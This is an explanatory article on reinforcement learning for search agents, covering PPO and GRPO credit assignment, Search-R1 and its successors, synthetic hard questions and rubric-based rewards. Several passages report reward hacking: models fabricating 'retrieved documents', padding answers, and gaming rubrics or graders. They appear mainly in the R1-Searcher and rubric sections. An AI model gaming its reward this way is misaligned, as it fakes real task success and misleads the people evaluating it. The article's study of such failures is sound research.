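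In PPO, the advantage depends on a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. With Search-R1's settings, the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction, apart from a small KL penalty. Suppose the value model predicts 0.4 at the start of the perfume question and 0.8 after Britney Spears's name appears. If the attempt earns a reward of 1, the tokens of the first query get an advantage of about 0.6, and those written after the name appears get about 0.2. PPO can therefore give some steps more credit than others, provided the predictions are good.

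### GRPO on the perfume question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two drawbacks of the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Jin and colleagues tested it as an alternative to PPO. With $G$ attempts per question, the objective becomes

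$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $i$ numbers the attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. The last term is the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, weighted by $\beta$, which is 0.001 in Search-R1. The advantage $A_i$ is the same for every token in an attempt, so it has no index $t$.

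Suppose the model makes five attempts at the perfume question, the number Jin and colleagues used for GRPO.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two useful searches | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2: the same two, then a redundant third | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3: the same two as attempt 1 | McComb | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4: stops at a page about Spears's hometown | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | −0.82 |
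| 5: no search | Houston | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4. Two rewards are 0.6 above it and three are 0.4 below, so the average squared distance is $(2 \times 0.36 + 3 \times 0.16)/5 = 0.24$ and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives $0.6/0.49 \approx 1.22$ and $-0.4/0.49 \approx -0.82$.

Every token the model wrote in attempt 2 gets +1.22, including the redundant search. Every token it wrote in attempt 3 gets −0.82, although its searches were as good as those in attempt 1 and its answer lacked only the state. The update still reinforces the useful searches overall, since they appear in two successes and one failure. A model can therefore learn to search without any reward for searching. Answering from memory failed in attempt 5, so the update makes that less likely, and it makes searching more likely because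 both successes began with a query.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all five attempts fail or all five succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. The update then comes only from the weak penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts all agree is

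$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With five attempts, the chance that all receive the same reward is about 6% for a question the model gets right half the time. It rises to 59% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and to 77% at 5%. On a collection of 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal. They also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For groups of five, the standard deviation is 0.49 with two or three successes and 0.40 with one or four.

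The same problem had arisen in 2017. When Buck and colleagues trained the selector for Active Question Answering, they dropped every question whose rewrites all earned the same reward, which removed about half the training data.

*DAPO* (2025) addresses this by sampling more questions and discarding the unanimous groups until the batch is full of mixed ones. In its experiments, training reached the same performance faster. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this removes most of the hardest questions and biases training toward those of medium difficulty. It instead adapts the sampling to each question, so that hard ones have a better chance of producing a correct answer to learn from.

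### What Search-R1 achieved

Jin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested the models on seven datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA need one fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions. All the methods with search used the same retriever and passages. The table gives the average exact match score over the seven datasets, in percent. A base model has only had pretraining, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests.

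| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Prompted to reason and search, as in *Search-o1* | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| One search, then an answer | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1, base model | 30.3 | 43.1 |
| Search-R1, instruction-tuned model | 32.5 | 38.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 41% and 20% are relative improvements over the method that searches once. The larger model scored 30.4% with that method and 43.1% with Search-R1, while the smaller one scored 27.0% and 32.5%. The Search-R1 scores are from the better of its two versions for each model.

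The comparison favors Search-R1 because the method that searches once was not trained on these datasets. Under exact match, a model can score higher just by learning how the reference answers are worded. Jin and colleagues did not train a model that searches once, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7-point gain came from learning the wording. The effect of search itself is clearer, since reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 27.6% without a search engine and 43.1% with one.

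During training, the 7-billion-parameter base model's responses first became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and the reward rose only slightly. After about 100 steps, the model began to search more often and the reward rose substantially. Retrieving three passages per search gave the best average, 43.1%, compared with 37.5% for one and 40.0% for five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage often misses the evidence, while five bring in irrelevant text that may teach the model to ignore its search results.

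### Which algorithm and which starting model

The comparison of PPO with GRPO had no consistent winner in average score.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion, base | 43.1 | 35.0 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 39.6 |

GRPO was slightly ahead in three of the four cases and far behind in the other. It learned faster because PPO's value model needs time to become useful, but GRPO's reward could collapse after many steps. Jin and colleagues preferred PPO for its stability. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter base model using GRPO with different numbers of attempts per question. The average score was 35.0% with five attempts, 36.3% with three and 41.0% with one. With one attempt, there is no group for comparison, so the method reduces to Williams's policy gradient from 1992. Larger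 groups sped up learning but made collapse more likely.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the collapse to a fall in the probability of correct responses. This could happen in the perfume example, because penalizing attempt 3 also lowers the probability of the searches it shares with attempts 1 and 2. As the model assigns lower probability to its responses, it spreads probability over more words, which makes further falls more likely. Late in one training run, the probability of correct responses fell for more than half of the questions examined.

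Instruction-tuned models started training with higher rewards than base models and learned faster, but both ended with similar rewards. On the test questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model did better with PPO than with GRPO, while the instruction-tuned model of the same size did better with GRPO, so these experiments give no general reason to prefer either algorithm.

In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a small reward for using the markers correctly. The 7-billion-parameter base model's average with GRPO rose from 35.0% to 42.0%, close to the 43.4% it reached with PPO and the same added reward. The 3-billion-parameter base model's average with PPO rose from 30.3% to 38.9%, and its Bamboogle score rose from 8.8% to 32.3%. The extra reward made results worse for several instruction-tuned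 models, which already followed the format better. Much of the apparent weakness of GRPO and of small base models therefore came from models failing to learn the format from the answer reward alone.

### A fixed copy of Wikipedia

Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, using a program that compared vectors to find passages, much as DPR had. The model could not open a page, follow a link or scroll, and never had to deal with advertisements, contradictory sites or pages that fail to load. A fixed collection is fast and costs little to query, and experiments are easier to compare when every method has the same evidence. But it gives the model no practice in judging whether a source is reliable.

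The quality of the search engine strongly affected what the model learned. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with four engines. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching and averaged 24.1%. With BM25, it searched increasingly often to make up for poor results and reached 35.2%. With the vector-based retriever, it reached 37.9% using a fast, approximate version and 43.0% using an exact one.

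The researchers also replaced the search engine after training. A model trained with the exact retriever scored 42.4% on Bamboogle with that retriever and 56.0% with Google. On a sample of SimpleQA, the same switch raised its score from 26.5% to 60.3%. The ability to write queries evidently carried over to a better engine, although the questions still had short, settled answers.

### R1-Searcher: first search, then answer

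A model cannot learn that searching helps if it never searches. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore split training into two stages. In the first, which used only 350 questions, the model received a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for following the format, regardless of its answer. WebGPT had instead used human demonstrations to teach the model to operate its tools.

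The second stage used 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and dropped the reward for searching. The reward was now the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, minus 2 points if the format was wrong. When Song and colleagues trained Meta's Llama without the first stage, it answered directly and never searched.

Researchers had to tighten the format rules several times because the models learned to get around them. Sometimes a model skipped the search query and made up its own "retrieved documents". When the reward required only that a response contain the reference answer, the model wrote long responses padded with extra information.

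Song and colleagues compared three versions of the answer reward, scoring each by the percentage of answers that contained the reference, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle. Training on F1 gave 60.6%, training on whether the reference appeared gave 59.5%, and training on exact match gave 39.7%. They suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended answers. But the exact match run did nearly as well as the others on HotpotQA and failed mainly on the other two sets, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. Search-R1 was also trained on exact match and scored 43.2% on Bamboogle, while Song and colleagues' exact match run scored 24.8% by the same measure.

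Their comparison with behavior cloning is more directly relevant to the change in training signal. They sampled 4,768 good trajectories from an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained the base model to copy them. It averaged 50.1%, compared with 60.6% for reinforcement learning. With Llama, the averages were 48.2% and 58.2%.

One question was when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained by reinforcement learning searched for the last king, found William IV and then searched for when he died. The cloned model treated George III as the last king and searched for when he died, which only confirmed the date for the wrong king. However, the demonstrations came from a small model, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

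R1-Searcher was also trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When Song and colleagues connected it to Google and had GPT-4o-mini summarize the pages, the number of Bamboogle answers that contained the reference answer rose from 66 to 78 out of 125, based on the relative gain they report.

### ReSearch: one dataset and partial credit

In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained only on MuSiQue, using GRPO with five attempts per question. They considered it impractical to have people label the reasoning steps. Their reward was the F1 score, or 0.1 if that was zero but the format was correct. With partial credit, fewer groups of attempts all earn the same reward. In the perfume example, "McComb" would earn about 0.67 instead of 0. If no attempt in a group contained a correct word, the model could still learn the format from that group, provided only some of the attempts followed it.

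| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | Exact match | F1, after a stage that rewards searching | F1 |
| Treatment of format | No reward | 0.5 in stage one; −2 for errors in stage two | 0.1 if the answer earns nothing |
| Training questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA (8,498 in all) | MuSiQue (19,938) |
| Main algorithm | PPO | Reinforce++, without a value model | GRPO |
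| Bamboogle, exact match, 7-billion base model | 43.2% | 45.6% | 43.2% |

Bamboogle is the fairest common test because none of the three systems was trained on it. They answered 54, 57 and 54 of its 125 questions correctly, so the differences in reward and algorithm had little effect there. The systems also used different retrieval settings. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) notes that such custom configurations are common in this research, and rebuilds Search-R1 to vary the prompt, the reward and the algorithm separately.

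ReSearch's instruction-tuned version with 32 billion parameters scored 56.8% on Bamboogle, compared with 42.4% for the 7-billion version. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the larger model did slightly worse, scoring 44.9% against 47.6%.

In one trajectory from training, the model recovered from a bad search. The question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returned passages about a different Martín Ramírez. The model wrote that it had made a mistake, added "political party" to the query, and received passages about Mexican politics. It then searched for the 2018 Mexican election and answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador. It also stated that Pech belonged to the Labor Party. The printed extracts do not confirm this, but the answer depended only on the country.

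Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of self-correction to reinforcement learning, since the template included no instruction to do it. They don't report how often the model corrected itself before training, so the example doesn't show how much of this behavior was new.

### The same signal in 2017 and 2025

Active Question Answering had also rewarded the final answer. Its objective and Search-R1's are very similar:

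$$J_{2017} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[\text{F1}(f(q)) - B(q_0)\big] + \lambda H$$

$$J_{2025} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, \mathcal{E})}\big[\text{EM}(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the first equation, $q$ is a rewrite of the clue $q_0$, $f(q)$ is the answer from the frozen reader BiDAF, $B$ is the baseline and $H$ is the entropy bonus. In the second equation, $y$ is a whole attempt at question $x$, including what the search engine $\mathcal{E}$ returned, and EM is the exact match reward. Both methods maximize the average score of the final answer and add a term that discourages the policy from collapsing.

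In 2017, a single rewrite produced with reinforcement learning scored only 2.2 F1 points higher than the original clue. In 2025, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 points higher in exact match than a model of the same size that was prompted to search. The tests and metrics differ, so these figures show only that the first gain was small and the second large.

The algorithm is unlikely to be the reason. Buck and colleagues had already used the central idea of GRPO, taking the average reward of several rewrites of the same clue as their baseline, and Search-R1 reached 41.0% with the 1992 method.

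The number of attempts does not explain it either. Buck and colleagues used 6.4 million examples (100,000 updates on batches of 64), while Jin and colleagues used about 256,000 (500 steps with batches of 512), or 25 times fewer. Each attempt by Jin and colleagues took far more computation, because a model with billions of parameters wrote several passages of reasoning and read the search results. No experiment compares the two approaches with equal computation.

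Searching several times per attempt probably helped Search-R1. Its gain over a single search averaged 16.1 points on the four multi-hop datasets and 8.3 points on the other three. This is only indirect evidence, because Jin and colleagues did not train a version limited to one search. Buck and colleagues had named sequential, iterative searching as future work in 2017.

The effect of reasoning between searches is equally hard to isolate, because every version of Search-R1 wrote out its reasoning. *ReAct* had found that such reasoning helped a prompted model only slightly on HotpotQA. In the follow-up study, a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 did worse after PPO training than the general-purpose base model, averaging 34.4% compared with 43.4%. It was slow to start searching, and with GRPO its training collapsed.

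There is direct evidence on two other differences. A query in Search-R1 could bring in new evidence, which a rewrite in 2017 could not, and the experiments with random passages and with no search engine show how much this helped. The 2025 policy also wrote the answer itself, so training could improve its reading and wording as well as its queries. Reinforcement learning without search raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.1% to 27.6%, which roughly indicates how much training can help without retrieval.

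Pretraining seems the most likely main cause, though this is an inference. The 2017 paraphraser at first made the clues harder to answer, whereas Qwen2.5 could already write sensible queries, read the results and recall many facts, which gave the policy gradient more early successes to reinforce. Larger models also did better in the follow-up, where base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and the format reward, averaged 38.2%, 42.0% and 49.1%. But larger models know more facts, reason better and follow the format more reliably. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without written reasoning, and with one search or several, on questions whose answers it does not already know.

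## 2025 to 2026: Training on the open web with synthetic questions and rubrics

Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch, which appeared in March 2025, learned to search fixed collections of text. In *DeepResearcher*, published the next month, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of similar size with a live search engine. They argued that training on a fixed collection assumes it contains everything the model needs, whereas information on the web may be missing, out of date or buried in irrelevant text.

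### Training against a live search engine

DeepResearcher started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Each query returns ten results with titles, URLs and short extracts, and the model chooses which pages to open. A separate reading agent goes through each page one segment at a time, notes anything relevant, and stops reading if the first segments look useless. The model receives only these notes from each page, and can make up to ten tool calls before it answers.

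At every training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 questions. These 4,096 attempts sent searches and page requests at about the same time, so Zheng and colleagues spread the work over 50 servers. Some websites blocked the program or sent it irrelevant content, and search providers limited the number of requests per second. The program retried failed requests. It also stored search results and reused them if the model sent an identical query within a set period, such as seven days, so this "live" training relied partly on saved results.

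The reward was the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, or −1 if the format was wrong. The 80,000 training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Zheng and colleagues removed questions whose reference answers would go out of date, such as who currently runs a company. They also removed every question that the starting model answered correctly without searching in any of ten tries. This addressed the problem that Zhao and colleagues later measured in Search-R1's training data, where the model could earn rewards from memory.

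The table compares DeepResearcher with the base version of Search-R1, which searched its copy of Wikipedia. "Judged correct" is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted as matching the reference.

| Dataset | Search-R1, F1 | DeepResearcher, F1 | Search-R1, judged correct | DeepResearcher, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.4 | 39.6 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
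| HotpotQA | 55.9 | 52.8 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.6 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 43.2 | 48.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |

Zheng and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that training on the real web is a fundamental requirement for a robust research agent. The largest gain is on 2WikiMultihopQA, which was in DeepResearcher's training data but not in Search-R1's. The next largest is on Bamboogle, where Search-R1 had gained 13.6 points in exact match when Jin and colleagues connected it to Google after training. R1-Searcher, which had also trained on a fixed collection, reached 65.6% on Bamboogle when it used Bing to search Wikipedia. DeepResearcher was still 7.2 points ahead, but it could search the whole web and choose its own pages, and it had trained on about ten times as many questions.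 A fair test would train two models on the same questions with the same tools, one on the live web and one on a stored copy.

In one of the printed trajectories, DeepResearcher fails to find the answer, and its output states this. Zheng and colleagues present this as honesty that emerged from training. But a refusal has an F1 of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess has a higher expected reward if it has any chance of sharing a word with the reference answer.

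### Writing hard questions by machine

DeepResearcher's questions were still fairly easy. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions about hard-to-find facts, R1-Searcher answered 0.4% correctly. In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab blamed the training data. They found that more than half of the trajectories used to train WebDancer, an earlier open agent, needed only two tool calls. Questions that need so few calls give a model no practice in dropping a bad lead or choosing among many candidates.

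People can write harder questions, as they did for BrowseComp, but that produced only 1,266. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes writing research-level questions and solutions by hand as extremely time-consuming and costly. WebSailor automates the work:

1. A program picks a rare person, place or thing from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. It searches the web for information about this entity and extracts related entities, which become points in a graph. The relationships between them become links.
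3. It moves on to one of the new entities or returns to an old one, and repeats the search until the graph has a set number of links. Returning to old entities produces a network instead of a single chain.
4. It selects a small part of the graph and turns it into a question and an answer.
5. It makes the clues vaguer. An exact date might become "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name might become an initial.

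The perfume question could go through the same process. The graph would link Curious to Britney Spears, its 2004 release and the company Elizabeth Arden, and would link Spears to McComb. With McComb as the target, the obscured question might be "Where was the singer born who launched a perfume in the mid-2000s with a company whose founder was born in Ontario?" None of these clues makes a good query alone, so the model has to identify the company, list the singers who worked with it, and check the dates.

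The new question also has a second answer, Houston, because Hilary Duff was born there and launched a perfume with Elizabeth Arden in 2006. A model that answered "Houston" would satisfy every clue but receive no reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ensures the reference answer fits the clues, but not that it is the only answer that does. One of their two printed examples also seems to have the wrong reference answer. It asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris.

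To measure the questions' difficulty, Li and colleagues tested two reasoning models with browsing tools. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 90.2% of WebDancer's training questions, 47.3% of WebSailor's training questions and 26.3% of BrowseComp questions. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 84.4%, 38.9% and 9.5%, respectively. When the researchers inspected WebSailor's questions, they found that some of the apparent difficulty came from ambiguity.

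WebSailor's 72-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% on BrowseComp, while the best earlier open agent in the comparison scored 3.8% and OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5%. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7%, higher than several 32-billion-parameter agents, which suggests that the training mattered more than model size.

Two months later, many of the same researchers reported 35.3% in *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They built denser graphs, with loops, and added other kinds of uncertainty besides vague clues. They also used a newer model that could already reason at length, and allowed training examples to be up to four times as long, so the improvement has several possible causes.

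Li and colleagues also tried training directly on BrowseComp's test questions. This worked substantially worse than training on synthetic questions, even though training on test questions normally inflates the score. They suggest that the human-written set is too small and varied for a model to learn a general pattern. The questions may also have been too hard for the model to learn from.

### Imitation returns as a first stage

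Hard questions made it harder to start with reinforcement learning alone, because the model rarely answered them correctly at first. WebSailor therefore begins with a short stage of behavior cloning, called a "cold start", so that the model is likely to succeed sometimes once reinforcement learning begins.

Open reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, supplied the demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept trajectories that ended in the correct answer, used more than five tool calls and were short enough for the new model to process. They then deleted the reasoning, because it was wordy and they did not want the new model to copy its style. Another model wrote a short reason for each action, based on the history so far, the action and its result. This shortens the demonstrations, but the reason given for a query can reflect what the query found, which the trained model will not know when it has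 to choose.

Just over 2,000 demonstrations were enough for WebSailor's cold start. In a comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning without the cold start produced a larger improvement but a much lower final score, and the gap was widest on BrowseComp. The model trained without demonstrations also still made far fewer tool calls. These results are compatible with R1-Searcher's, where reinforcement learning beat cloning on easier questions. Cloning can get a model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then make it succeed more often. In WebSailor, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate proportionally much more than the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed.

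Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba released in September 2025, extended the imitation stage. It has 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for any one token. Its training had three main stages:

1. In *mid-training*, the model learned to predict the next token in a large body of synthetic agent data, including plans, tool calls and long trajectories. The team added this stage because ordinary pretraining text contains little of this behavior.
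2. In supervised fine-tuning, it copied filtered trajectories from strong open models.
3. In reinforcement learning, it received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team gave no reward for format, which the model had already learned.

The team used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the perfume example, the advantages would be +0.6 and −0.4 instead of +1.22 and −0.82. The team also ignored some failed attempts, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because training on every failure eventually made the policy collapse. To avoid groups with identical rewards, they began with questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. As the model improved, a background process removed questions that had become too easy and added harder ones.

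Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, below the 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research, but its 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam was above OpenAI's 26.6%. Its BrowseComp score rose to 58.3% when several copies worked in parallel and another model combined their findings. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* concludes that the quality of the data and the stability of the environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. It gives no scores for versions that skip a training stage, so it is unclear how much mid-training contributed.

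#### Starting from a reasoning model

Other companies put more weight on reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in June 2025 that its Kimi-Researcher had improved from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam almost entirely through reinforcement learning. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce applied reinforcement learning directly to models that other companies had already trained to reason. They wanted to add search skills without weakening the models' reasoning. Their method needed no new search demonstrations, but the starting models had already had extensive training, which in some cases included tool use.

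Nguyen and colleagues found that long attempts could dominate the updates. An attempt with 50 tool calls contributes ten times as many steps as one with five, whether or not it is any better. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the number of tool calls rose rapidly while performance fell, because the model was repeating identical calls. Penalties for long attempts did not stop this. They instead divided each attempt's advantage by its number of steps, $T_i$:

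$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)\; T_i}$$

In the perfume example, the attempt with two searches has three steps, counting the answer, so each step gets $1.22/3 \approx 0.41$. The attempt with a redundant third search has four steps, so each gets about 0.31. The redundant search still receives credit, but each step of the shorter successful attempt now has a stronger effect. With this change, tool use grew more slowly and performance improved.

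Models trained mainly on single questions tended to give up early or repeat themselves in long exchanges. For these models, the group also put all earlier tool calls and results into one growing question and left out the earlier reasoning. The table shows the effects of this format and of training separately, in percent. FRAMES is a set of multi-hop questions.

| Model and method | FRAMES | Humanity's Last Exam |
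|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, usual format | 52.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, new format | 58.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, new format and reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| QwQ-32B, usual format | 58.0 | 12.3 |
| QwQ-32B, new format | 68.0 | 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B, new format and reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 16.2 |

The new format helped both models more than training did on FRAMES, but training helped more on Humanity's Last Exam. The group's best model started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which already handled long exchanges well. It scored 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the 17.3% OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss-20b.

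#### Teaching the interface before the search

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, also started from gpt-oss-20b but gave imitation a narrow, explicit role. Their agent finds documents and leaves the answer to another model. A program around the agent, which they call a harness, tracks the documents found and selected, the claims checked and the space remaining. The policy decides what to search for, keep and verify, and when to stop.

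Supervised training taught the model to operate this interface. GPT-5.4 supplied the demonstrations, and an attempt qualified even if its final selection contained only 10% of the relevant documents. Attempts with poor search results could still demonstrate the command format and the routine of searching, selecting and checking. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's search decisions, with one reward at the end of each attempt.

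The reward depends largely on documents, so it revives the signal that Nogueira and Cho used in 2017. Its main term combines precision $P$, the share of selected documents that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of relevant documents that the agent selected:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

With $\beta = 2$, recall counts more heavily than precision. If there are 10 relevant documents and an agent selects 20 documents, 8 of them relevant, $P$ is 0.4, $R$ is 0.8 and $F_2$ is about 0.67. If it selects only 4 documents, all relevant, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.4 and $F_2$ is about 0.45. Further terms reward relevant documents found at any point and documents that contain the answer. Others penalize finding the answer but leaving it out of the selection, and taking many turns. Jiang and colleagues also added a small bonus for using different tools, because a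 policy rewarded only for discovery can end up searching repeatedly and never checking anything.

Averaged over eight test sets, Harness-1's selections contained 73.0% of the relevant documents. Tongyi DeepResearch reached 61.6%, GPT-5.4 about 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 76.4%. The original gpt-oss-20b found 59% of the relevant documents in its searches but selected only 26%, while Harness-1 found 81% and selected 73%. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping relevant documents after finding them. The comparison with Tongyi DeepResearch is less direct, because Alibaba trained that model to give answers, not to return a set of documents.

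### Grading reports that have no reference answer

The Tongyi team had rewarded only answers, and it said that the faithfulness and usefulness of its reports still needed improvement. To train models on reports, developers had to return to judging quality, as OpenAI had done for deep research, but they now mostly used models as judges.

Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write both the report assignments and the rubrics. Another model graded each report on criteria such as factual accuracy, compliance with the request, writing and citations. It also ranked reports written for the same assignment, and the reward combined this ranking with the separate scores. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar judge that scores a finished report against fixed rubrics. StepFun chose PPO over GRPO because PPO's value model can help distinguish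 a report that scored well by luck from one produced by good research.

In its simplest form, a rubric reward is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the grade on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose four reports on a disputed medical treatment are graded on two equally weighted criteria, whether they cite at least one trial and whether they describe the side effects. If every report meets both, every reward is 1 and GRPO gets no training signal, even if three of the reports cite only favorable trials.

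*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and others, addressed this with rubrics that change during training. The initial criteria draw on search results for the question, so they can include facts the grader might lack. During training, a language model compares several of the policy's current reports and writes new criteria that capture the differences between them. In the medical example, if only one report discusses the trials that found no benefit, the model might add this as a criterion. That report would then score 1 and the others about 0.67. The researchers drop criteria on which all the reports get the same grade and keep those that separate the reports best. Some of the new criteria are negative and penalize tricks the policy has started to use.

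DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters and, like Tongyi DeepResearch, went through supervised training first. On four sets of long-form research questions, it did better than earlier open models and matched or exceeded several commercial systems. Those tests also rely heavily on model graders and rubrics, so they are stronger evidence that the model learned to meet such criteria than that readers would find its reports more useful.

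#### Rubrics compared with human preferences

Developers probably replaced human raters partly because human rating takes so long. At WebGPT's rate of about 10 minutes per comparison, one comparison for each of the 4,096 attempts in a single DeepResearcher training step would take about 680 hours. WebGPT avoided rating every attempt by training a reward model on comparisons collected in advance, but the model being trained can start to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A general-purpose grader with a rubric can judge new kinds of answers without new human ratings, and developers can change the criteria at any time.

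Specific criteria can make judgments more consistent, as Sparrow's rules did. With a rubric, developers can also see which criterion a report failed, whereas a human preference is a single choice that may reflect accuracy, style, length or several of these.

But human preferences can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list in a rubric. A rater may dislike a report because it is repetitive or misses the point, even if the instructions mention neither fault. A policy trained on a rubric could learn to write one shallow sentence on each expected topic, or to add sections in case a criterion requires them. With human preferences, it can instead gain by sounding confident, agreeing with the reader's assumptions or quoting only sources that support its claims.

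Neither signal eliminates claims that are supported but false. A rubric might require a citation for every important claim, but a grader that is given only the report cannot check whether the cited page supports the claim. If it were also given the page, the grader would catch invented support but not an unreliable source. Evolving rubrics can penalize a trick after the policy starts using it, but only if the model that writes the criteria detects it. If all the policy's reports share the same fault, comparing them may not reveal it.

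### Live, stored and simulated search

Reliable grading is of little use if the search engine behaves unpredictably. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* explains that when a tool fails or returns inconsistent results, developers cannot tell whether a bad outcome came from the policy or the tool. The policy gradient does not separate these causes either, so it makes a good query less likely if that query happens to time out. Alibaba's teams therefore put a management layer between the model and the web. It stores results, limits the rate of requests, retries failures and switches to a backup search provider when necessary.

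The Tongyi DeepResearch team also built an offline environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with its own synthetic questions, to test changes to the algorithm quickly and cheaply. Rewards rose there much as they did on the real web. This supports using a copy for experiments, although similar reward curves do not show that a model learns the same skills in both environments. The team still did the final training on the real web.

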